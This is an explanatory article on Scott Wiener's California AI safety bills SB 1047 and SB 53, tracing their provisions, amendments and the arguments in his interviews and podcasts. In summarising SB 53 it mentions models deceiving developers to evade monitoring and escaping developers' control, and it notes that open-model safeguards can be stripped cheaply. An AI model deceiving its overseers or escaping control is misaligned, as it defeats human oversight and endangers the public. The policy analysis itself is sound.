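# Scott Wiener's interviews and podcast appearances on AI risk

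## Scott Wiener, his two AI bills and the interviews he gave

Scott Wiener is a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who wrote two California bills on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and reduce the risks they found. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It requires leading developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Wiener argued for both bills in many interviews, podcasts and speeches, which are the main public source for his views on AI.

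Born in Philadelphia in 1970, Wiener practised law in San Francisco, served on the city's Board of Supervisors from 2011 and joined the state Senate in December 2016. He became known for laws that speed up homebuilding. After federal regulators dropped their net neutrality rules, he wrote California's 2018 law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Making Sense, Harris (2024) also credits him with laws on mental health insurance, prison sentencing and corporate climate disclosure. In November 2026 San Francisco voters elected him to the seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi is giving up, and he takes office on 3 January 2027.

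Wiener says housing has too much red tape and technology has too little, according to Soumoshree Mukherjee's summary of his appearance on The RegulatingAI Podcast. This is his explanation for two positions that might look inconsistent, loosening the rules for builders and tightening them for AI companies.

### From an outline to a law

Wiener began in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill", which lets a legislator publish a plan and collect comments before writing the full text. His office described the plan, which already contained most of SB 1047, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Companies building frontier models (the most capable of their time) would test them for safety risks and tell the state in advance how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess these disclosures and carry out audits. Companies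 that failed to take precautions would face strong liability, and cloud providers would have to know who was renting enough computing power to train such a model.

Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, gives the dates for SB 1047, and the legislative tracker LegiScan, in *CA SB53* (2025), gives the votes on its successor:

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
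- 21 May 2024: the Senate passes it, 32 to 1.
- 15 August 2024: Wiener amends it substantially after advice from industry.
- 28–29 August 2024: the Assembly passes it, 48 to 16, and the Senate approves the amended text, 30 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it and convenes an expert working group.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- 28 May 2025: the Senate passes it, 37 to 0.
- 17 June 2025: the working group publishes its final report.
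- 9 July 2025: Wiener announces that he is expanding SB 53.
- 12–13 September 2025: the Assembly passes the expanded bill, 59 to 7, and the Senate agrees, 29 to 8.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs it.
- 1 January 2026: the law takes effect.

By the summer of 2024, the quarrel over SB 1047 was so bitter that Wiener compared it to the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs in *West Side Story* (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury and a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, both of which had worried developers. Ten days earlier, Wiener had signalled the second change on the Lawfare Daily podcast, where he said he was "not wedded" to the division, which the AI company Anthropic had asked him to drop (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*).

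In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected that SB 1047 picked out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He added that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led Newsom's working group. They endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener's office presented the new SB 53 as a way of carrying out that approach.

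The Senate voted unanimously for SB 53 in May 2025, when the bill consisted chiefly of protections for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, and eight senators opposed the whole package when the Senate voted on it in September. By then he had also made concessions to opponents. According to the committee, these included dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

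### A duty to test and a duty to disclose

SB 1047's duties applied to "covered models". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also included models adapted from a covered model, if the adaptation took enough computing power and cost more than $10 million. Tech Brew (2024) reported that critics called the computing threshold arbitrary. A state agency could have changed that threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum, which would have risen only with inflation.

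The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

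Testing mattered because SB 1047 prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Piper (2024), interviewing Wiener for Vox, asked him who decides what is reasonable. Under the final text, the Attorney General could sue, and a court would then consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had managed the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. The developer would therefore have made the first judgment, but a court could later have disagreed.

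A violation that caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and a court order.

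SB 53 contains no such prohibition. The enacted text, which the tracking service GovBuddy carries as *SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies developers by revenue instead of models by cost. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

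The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. In the committee's words, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

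The change of test reduces the obligations of a startup with little revenue. SB 1047 would have applied in full to such a startup if it trained a model above the computing threshold at a cost of more than $100 million. Under SB 53, the same startup must report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. It does not have to publish a framework, and the $1 million penalty clause covers only large developers.

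SB 53 also changed the definition of harm, dropping the open-ended clause on comparable harms. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

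Incident reports differ in a way that the headline deadlines, 72 hours under SB 1047 and 15 days under SB 53, do not bring out. Suppose that someone steals the weights of a frontier model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. SB 1047 would have made the developer report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A report is due before anyone is hurt in one case: when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. (If any incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.)

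Wiener described SB 1047 to Martínez (2024), on NPR, as a "really light touch, basic safety approach". The Assembly committee later used almost the same phrase for SB 53, in a sentence that also called it much narrower than SB 1047. The committee's use is easier to defend, because SB 1047 could have kept a product off the market, and that is substantial regulation whatever one thinks of its merits.

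### CalCompute

Both bills also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that cannot afford to rent as much computing power as the large companies. SB 294 included the plan from the start, and Wiener's office said at the time that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, anonymous supporters of the bill credit the idea to the advocacy group Economic Security Project Action.

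CalCompute gave Wiener something to offer the industry along with the new duties, and his office announced both in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. Wiener told Semafor that similar programs elsewhere had concentrated on academic research (Albergotti, 2024, *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*). He believed CalCompute would be the first for people who were simply building AI models, at little or no cost to them.

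The legislature enacted a much more modest plan. SB 53 creates a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, estimate its cost and suggest possible funding sources. Its report is due by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. The work begins only if the legislature sets money aside for it, a condition SB 1047 also carried. In *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, KQED pointed out in 2024 that Wiener had just become chair of the Senate's budget committee, which put him in an unusually good position to find the money.

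### The record of interviews

Wiener gave most of his interviews while one of his bills was still awaiting a vote or a signature. When he went on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who follow AI closely, in May 2024, SB 1047 was before the legislature, and the conversation covered open-source models, penalties and the burden on developers. He gave the keynote speech in Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025) on 8 July 2025, the day amendments expanded SB 53. TechCrunch published its interview, Zeff (2025), *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, the day SB 53 reached Newsom's desk. The two exceptions are the RegulatingAI conversation, which he recorded after SB 53 had passed, and the Scaling Laws podcast, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, which appeared three weeks after the signing.

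| Date | Outlet | Interviewer | Format | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2024 | Semafor | Albergotti | Written interview | Full, edited |
| May 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | Nathan Labenz | Podcast | Chapter list |
| 15 July 2024 | Fortune | Goldman | News article | Quotations only |
| July 2024 | Vox | Piper | Written interview | Condensed |
| 31 July 2024 | Tech Brew | Staff reporter | News article | Quotations only |
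| 5 August 2024 | Lawfare Daily | Frazier | Podcast | Automatic transcript |
| 12 August 2024 | Making Sense | Harris | Podcast, with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio | Episode notes only |
| 2024, before the veto | KQED | Staff reporter | News article | Quotations only |
| 2024, before the veto | NPR | Martínez | Radio | Transcript |
| 8 July 2025 | Capitol Weekly | None | Keynote speech | Audio |
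| 23 September 2025 | TechCrunch | Zeff | Written interview | Lightly edited |
| 21 October 2025 | Scaling Laws | Frazier and Rozenshtein | Podcast | Transcript |
| After SB 53 passed | RegulatingAI | Sanjay Puri | Podcast | Paraphrase by Mukherjee |

Wiener's interviews are good evidence of which arguments he chose, which objections he felt he had to answer and when he was ready to concede a point. They are weaker evidence of what he thought in private, because he was usually trying to persuade an audience. On Lawfare Daily, he said that SB 1047 did "nothing more" than ask the largest labs to carry out the safety testing they had already promised. Later in the same conversation, he mentioned that developers would have to be able to shut their models down. The bill also let the Attorney General sue them, which no voluntary promise had done. His descriptions of what a bill does therefore have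 to be checked against its text.

The published wording may also differ from what Wiener said. Semafor, Vox and TechCrunch edited their interviews before publishing them, so if a qualification is missing, an editor may have removed it. Lawfare warns that software produced its 2024 transcript, which contains obvious errors. In one answer, Wiener asks whether Congress has passed a privacy law "secures later", where he must have said "six years later". In another, the transcript omits the name of the company that had offered to support an amended SB 1047, and only the surrounding exchange makes clear that he meant Anthropic. Mukherjee's article on the RegulatingAI podcast hardly quotes Wiener, and its livelier phrases may not be his.

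## Press interviews of February to July 2024: SB 1047 as a pro-innovation bill

Hardly anyone had attacked SB 1047 when Wiener spoke to Semafor in February 2024, about two weeks after he introduced it. He told Albergotti that he had expected people to start yelling at him and was "pleasantly surprised" when they did not. He had assumed that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little or no regulation, would hate the bill, but even they had mostly sent comments. More people seemed to be angry about another of his bills, which would have put speed limiters in new cars.

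In that interview, Wiener said that AI safety and AI innovation "go hand in hand" because the public would lose confidence in the industry if AI were unsafe. He also said a clear standard would help companies because they would know what the state expected of them. Albergotti asked why the state should step in when fear of lawsuits already made developers cautious. Wiener answered that some labs took safety less seriously than others, and he mentioned one large corporation, which he would not name, whose precautions had caused concern. He was still making much the same case six months later, in an August letter to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticised the bill. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that innovation and public safety were "complementary".

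A disaster would hurt the whole industry, so the argument about trust is a sound reason to prevent disasters. But it does not show that this particular bill would prevent them without unacceptable downsides, a claim that opponents came to dispute.

The bill became more contentious in May. The day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) published an open letter responding to a "flurry" of social media posts, some of which he considered inaccurate and inflammatory. By early June, startup founders were increasing their efforts to stop the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Later that month, the startup investor Y Combinator released a letter signed by more than 140 founders, as Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also published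 a letter.

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms point by point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal, although Y Combinator had been among the first organisations he approached in 2023. Two weeks later, Goldman quoted him in Fortune as saying, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

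### The light-touch argument

Piper's interview, which Vox published that July as *Inside the fight over California's new AI bill*, is the most useful of the three, because she put the critics' objections to him one by one. She began with the fear that officials would abuse their discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. Wiener replied by listing what he had left out of the bill:

- Developers would not need a licence, although some chief executives had said that they should.
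- They would not face strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it has been.
- They would not need an agency's permission to release a model.

The remaining duty was to carry out the safety tests that the companies said they were already doing or planned to do. If the tests revealed a significant risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to take steps to reduce that risk, though not to eliminate it.

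The list is accurate, but it compares SB 1047 with stricter laws that California did not have, while the companies were comparing it with existing rules, which included nothing like it. The list also does not answer Piper's question about who decides what is reasonable. Wiener conceded to her that SB 1047 was "a serious bill" and "a big bill". An analysis for the California Assembly that summer called it "a strong framework for effective oversight".

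In his July letter, Wiener argued that a law was needed even though companies were already doing the tests, because voluntary commitments may change when a company gets new leaders or faces new competitors. That is a good reason for a law, but it also means the law would have been a bigger change than he suggested, since a company can abandon a promise much more easily than a legal duty.

Critics also found the duty vague. Until August, the bill required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In its reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that the bill's only explanation of this phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm had a point, but it had earlier told the public that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for anything dangerous.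 The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the same definition ruled out such a requirement.

Wiener changed the bill's standard to "reasonable care" in August. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, checked the main claims about the bill against its text in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). It said the new standard probably demanded less of developers but gave them more legal certainty, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

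### Who could already sue

Wiener argued that developers already faced far more liability than SB 1047 would create. Under ordinary negligence law, anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer for failing to act reasonably, whatever the model cost. SB 1047 would let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. Some critics had compared the bill to making engine manufacturers liable for car accidents. Wiener told Piper that engine manufacturers are liable if their negligence contributed to the crash. He said he had never heard a rebuttal from founders, investors or the large companies.

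Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August. The firm argued that software usually comes with a contract, and that where a contract applies, courts tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. SB 1047 would add duties that negligence law does not spell out, such as the safety protocol and the audits. The Attorney General could then seek large penalties, or a court order to shut down or delete a model.

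The point about contracts applies little to SB 1047, which dealt largely with deaths and physical destruction rather than purely financial losses. The victims of a biological weapon would also have had no contract with the developer. But the firm was right that the bill created new liability. The California Legislature's final text made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so the Attorney General's powers would have added to the private lawsuits that were already possible. It also voided any contract meant to shift a developer's liability under the bill to its customers.

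Wiener told Semafor in February that he did not mean to "supplant or replace" existing remedies. In August, he said on Lawfare Daily that it was inaccurate to claim the bill would impose significant new liability. The bill's text supports his view that existing law was already broad, but it also supports Andreessen Horowitz's view that the bill added to that law.

Wiener made a clearer mistake in his July letter, which said the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its tests or precautions and a catastrophe then occurred. According to Brookings, the bill at that time let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and the August amendments changed this. Even the California Legislature's final text allowed lawsuits in more cases than Wiener described. Penalties did not depend on a catastrophe, and the Attorney General could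 seek a court order over a violation alone.

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about whether the bill covered startups. Wiener said it did not, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several startups in its portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training. The bill exempted models based on their training cost, regardless of who developed them, so it could cover some startups and not others.

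Andreessen Horowitz was less convincing when it warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) quotes the definition of a developer, which required someone to train or fine-tune a model (train an existing one further on new data) above the bill's thresholds. The threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25 computing operations. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded it, but the firm was counting the computing power used to train those models originally, and the threshold applied only to the fine-tuning.

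### The claim about prison

Y Combinator told founders that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The claim came from a provision in the April 2024 text of SB 1047 that required a senior officer of the company to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying with the bill. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. On Lawfare Daily, he called the prison claim "absolutely false".

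Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about the law of perjury, but objected that the officer would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause, and might face prosecution for leaving out some dire possibility. The firm argued that lawyers would therefore advise companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative, and said that this had already happened with financial disclosures.

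The law plainly supports Wiener against Y Combinator's version of the claim. Brookings explains that a California prosecutor must show that a person accused of perjury knew the statement was false, and an officer who had failed to foresee a danger could not have known that. But "absolutely false" was too strong while the provision was still in the bill, because an officer who deliberately lied in a certificate could have gone to prison, as Wiener's own letter acknowledged. The warning about padded certificates was also reasonable, whether or not anyone would actually have gone to prison.

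Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, and Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported that no criminal penalties remained. A senior officer would still have had to sign a statement about the same subjects, but lying in it would have brought only civil liability. Brookings thought the change might make little difference, since prosecutors seldom charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. If so, the clause had added little to the bill's force while allowing Wiener's opponents to talk about jail.

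### Open source

In this debate, open-source AI models are models whose weights the developer publishes, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example, and many startups build on them. SB 1047 raised problems for developers of these models because they could not shut down copies on other people's computers and might be held responsible for what strangers did to those copies.

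Wiener tried to solve the shutdown problem in June. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an early amendment that exempted some openly licensed models. A later one limited the shutdown duty for copies and modified versions to those "controlled by a developer". Wiener told Piper that it was now "crystal clear" that developers did not have to shut down models that had left their possession. But it was still unclear, because the amended definition also listed "a covered model" separately, without the condition about control. Andreessen Horowitz seized on this omission.

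Fei-Fei Li, later one of the leaders of Newsom's working group, also argued in Fortune that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely calls her claim false and adds that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup. The startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Brookings considers the wording ambiguous, which seems fairer. Wiener had made his intention clear in public, but developers would have had to comply with the text. In August he amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer controlled.

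Li also feared that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models. The bill's thresholds make this hard to believe. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* notes that, after the August amendments, a programmer who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an open model would not have counted as its developer. Piper raised a stronger form of the worry with Wiener, that Meta might become too cautious to release new Llama models, which would hurt everyone who relied on them.

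Wiener replied by pointing to the amendment on fine-tuning. Under the May 2024 version of the bill, people could keep altering a model indefinitely and its original developer would remain liable. After the amendment, he told Piper, anyone who made "more than minimal changes" would at some point have created a new model, for which the original developer was not responsible. The amendment's actual threshold was $10 million, which is far more than minimal. According to Brookings, someone can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

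The final text of SB 1047 also required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Meta would therefore have had to consider what someone could do with a Llama model after removing its protections. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, Meta could not have released it. This is a real burden on open source, but removing safeguards is the easiest way to make an open model dangerous, and a bill about catastrophic risk could hardly have ignored it.

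On Lawfare Daily, by contrast, Frazier asked whether a bill meant to prevent catastrophes should be stricter with highly capable open models such as Llama 3.1, which Meta had just released. Wiener said no, because open models gave more people access to AI and let outsiders find and fix faults, including safety faults. He said they also carried risks, so he would neither ban nor exempt them. Meta had promised governments that it would test its models, he added, and the bill would hold it to that promise.

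Wiener mentioned that Lawrence Lessig, a prominent advocate of open source, had concerns about how Meta released its models. Later that month, Lessig (2024) sided with Wiener in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*.

Frazier then asked how the developer of an open model could give reasonable assurance about a hostile user in another country. Wiener said he was "not a technologist", suggested red teaming (having experts try to make a model misbehave) and said that Meta claimed to be doing such tests already. This did not really answer Frazier, who wanted to know whether any test could show what a model would do after strangers had changed it.

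Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, supported the aim of making developers more accountable. But he told Goldman that the bill misunderstood who trains large models, since public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers may train them, as well as companies. The final text partly supports his point, since it covered associations and any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert".

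Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI, such as nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes. Ng told Goldman that he had discussed SB 1047 with Wiener by phone, but that Wiener "didn't say much" and the later changes to the bill did not resolve Ng's concerns. Wiener answered that other bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. On Lawfare Daily, he added that some people who asked for rules on uses were opposing those bills too. This was a fair complaint about some of the lobbying, though not about Ng, who had named a rule he would welcome.

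The substantive disagreement between Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz was about timing. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker, and Wiener also wanted developers to make attacks harder beforehand if they reasonably could. He saw no reason to choose between the two approaches.

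### Would AI companies leave California?

Y Combinator warned that the bill would give developers a "massive incentive" to leave California, because companies outside the state would escape it. Wiener replied that SB 1047 applied to anyone who did business in the state. He told Piper that a company in Miami would still have to comply unless it cut itself off from California. He also said that opponents of the state's 2018 data privacy law had predicted the same exodus, which had not happened. In his July letter, he wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing" as centres of innovation.

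Andreessen Horowitz could not find the rule about doing business in California in the bill, and the final text does not contain it either. Courts generally presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, and the firm concluded that a developer could avoid SB 1047 by moving away. A court might still have applied the bill to an outside company that sold its models to Californians, but Wiener was relying on that outcome and had not written it into the bill. The firm also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce, which is harder to maintain if companies could escape the bill by moving.

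As evidence that companies do leave, the firm cited 2023 figures showing that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses and that both San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs. It also named Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere. None of this isolates the effect of regulation or shows much about AI companies in particular. The firm's European example was more relevant. Apple and Meta had said they would hold back some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. This suggests that companies might stay where they are and make Californians wait for new models, which is a different danger from the one Y Combinator described.

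Wiener's precedent also has limits, because companies' acceptance of a privacy law does not prove that they would have accepted SB 1047. A privacy law governs how companies handle personal data, while SB 1047 could have stopped a developer from releasing its main product. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither side's prediction was tested.

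## The Lawfare and Making Sense podcasts of August 2024: catastrophic risk and the people who raised it

At the end of the Lawfare Daily podcast of 5 August 2024, Kevin Frazier asked Wiener for his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster for humanity. Wiener gave no number of his own but said other people's figures included 1 and 40 percent. He thought Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had said 15 percent, which was "still concerning". He then said, "I'm not a doomer", and moved on to the power grid.

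He said criminals already try to shut down power grids and banking systems, so people can see the danger without imagining robots "rounding everyone up". He called such an attack "a very tangible thing that people can get their heads around".

This was a sensible choice for a legislator. To warn of an attack on the grid, he only had to argue that AI could make a familiar crime easier or more destructive. Warning of an AI takeover would have meant defending a theory of how machines might come to act against people, and AI scientists disagree sharply about that.

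But the choice also had drawbacks. If criminals already attack power grids, opponents can reply, as Andreessen Horowitz did, that the law already forbids it. Wiener then needs to show that AI models would add much to what attackers can do without them, and he offered Frazier no evidence of that. He was also describing only part of his bill, which took some of the doomers' worries seriously. SB 1047 covered serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and it required developers to be able to shut their models down, a precaution that makes most sense if the model itself might be the problem.

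### Proving a negative

Frazier also raised the objection that SB 1047 required developers to prove a negative, since no test can show that a model will never help cause a catastrophe. Wiener replied, much as he had to Piper, that a developer would only have to test its model reasonably and reduce any serious risk it found. He said that "life is about risk" and that trying to eliminate it could also do harm, for example by undermining innovation.

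Wiener's account of the legal duty is mostly right, but he left out the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution and still had a very dangerous model could not have released it.

Wiener's answer to the scientific part of the objection was weaker. If a developer hires biologists to spend a month trying to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, and they fail, the model may be unable to help with weapons, or a cleverer question may have worked. Success would have proved that the model is dangerous, but failure proves much less, and how much depends on how good the testers were. Wiener left the question of how to test to experts. He pointed out that the labs said they were already testing and had promised to do so at the White House and in Seoul. That shows that tests exist, which some opponents had denied,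 but not that they are good enough for a developer or a court to conclude that a model is reasonably safe.

Legislators often leave technical methods to specialists, and a law that fixed the tests of 2024 would soon have been out of date. Courts similarly judge doctors largely by the standards of their profession. But medicine has had a long time to develop those standards, while frontier AI had little more than the procedures of a few companies. A court would have compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so a bad test might have looked reasonable if the whole industry had tested badly.

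Frazier asked whether Wiener would amend the bill if he heard that reasonable assurance was not feasible for some uses of open models. Wiener said only that he had kept "an open door for a year and a half". His switch to "reasonable care" ten days later partly met the objection, because developers would have to act carefully but would no longer have to be confident about the result.

### Bengio's argument on Making Sense

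A week after the Lawfare interview, Wiener and Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, appeared on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Harris says in his episode notes that they discussed why people discount the danger of an AI arms race. The fullest written account of the conversation is a machine-generated summary, which is a fair guide to the topics but not to the speakers' exact words.

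According to the summary, Bengio used to think that human-level AI was a long way off, but the rapid progress that ChatGPT represented changed his mind. He did not claim to know when such AI would arrive. He relied on the precautionary principle, which holds that people should act to reduce the risk of a possible catastrophe even when scientists cannot yet say how likely it is. Wiener spoke more practically, explaining how people in the industry had brought their concerns to him and why California should act when Congress was so slow to regulate technology.

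Bengio's argument rests on how little anyone knows about future AI systems, whereas Wiener had told Frazier about crimes that everyone already understands. Bengio's is the better argument for a bill like SB 1047, which singled out the largest models, because those are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before. A criminal might attack a bank with a much smaller model. Bengio's argument also applies to the takeover scenarios that Wiener had set aside a week earlier.

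The precautionary principle doesn't specify how much precaution is enough, so much depends on the cost. Supporters of the bill estimated that safety testing would take 2 to 3 percent of a large lab's budget, according to the summary. If so, even a small chance of catastrophe would justify the expense. But the estimate seems to cover only the testing, and Andreessen Horowitz was also worried about lawsuits and court orders. According to the summary, the bill would have protected companies from liability if they carried out the evaluations diligently. The protection in the bill's text was weaker, since a court would make the final judgment.

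### The dinners and the effective altruists

Wiener says he took up AI safety because people in the industry asked him to. He gave his fullest account in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), after Frazier asked why he had spent so much political capital on AI. Startup founders and AI lab employees, people he respected and trusted, wanted to talk to him about safety. He went to "a series of dinners and salons", where they described the promise and risks of their work. They worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs, and they wanted to explore a policy. He told Piper and Zeff a similar story. On Lawfare Daily he said he had started work a year and a half earlier, which would be early 2023.

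Some critics instead attributed the bill to effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members think AI is among the greatest threats to humanity. The movement did have a connection to the bill. One of the bill's sponsors (in California, outside groups that back a bill and often help draft it) was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had published a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On the movement's online forum, the post *Californians tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047* asked readers to lobby for the bill, and a commenter recommended the Making Sense episode as background.

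Effective altruists supported SB 1047 and probably influenced it. Advocacy groups normally do this, and it does not show that Wiener was acting on the movement's behalf or hiding anything. Some of the founders and lab employees at the dinners may have been effective altruists, but Wiener has not said who they were.

Frazier put a milder version of the charge to Wiener, that he had held "cloak and dagger" sessions and listened to only one side. Wiener blamed "conspiracy-brain", especially on X. He said he had texted the public outline of September 2023 to venture capitalists and senior people in technology, including some he expected to dislike it, and "you could hear a pin drop". Before introducing SB 1047, he also sent a draft to several people who later opposed it. He said some of them had told him it looked reasonable, but he would not name them.

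The outline was public, so Wiener is right that the bill was not a secret. The complaint that he heard one side first is harder to dismiss. By his own account, the people at the dinners were already worried and wanted to explore a policy, and he asked likely opponents for comments only once he had an outline. Many laws begin this way, because people who see no problem seldom approach a legislator about it. But it meant that the sceptics were commenting on the details of a plan when many of them did not think the state needed one.

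Alan Rozenshtein, Frazier's co-host, suggested that Wiener belonged to the AI safety movement, "very broadly construed". Wiener neither accepted nor rejected the label. He described a spectrum with effective altruists at one end and accelerationists at the other, and said most people were in between. He thought most people want AI to cure diseases and the government to protect public safety. He seemed to describe the cautious extreme as people who "don't want to see anything happen", which is a poor description of effective altruists, some of whom work at AI companies.

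People in AI safety had fewer doubts about where he belonged. A few days after he won his seat, a San Francisco reporter, Pho (2026), published *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*.

### Anthropic's amendments and the campaign money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had written that it would support SB 1047 if Wiener made certain changes. He told Frazier that he was "generally positive" about them. He was willing to give up the Frontier Model Division because he thought it had "very, very little authority". It would mainly have received developers' reports, while the Attorney General enforced the law. Anthropic also wanted to exclude some national security uses from the definition of critical harm. Wiener was open to this because federal law might override the state's rules on those uses anyway.

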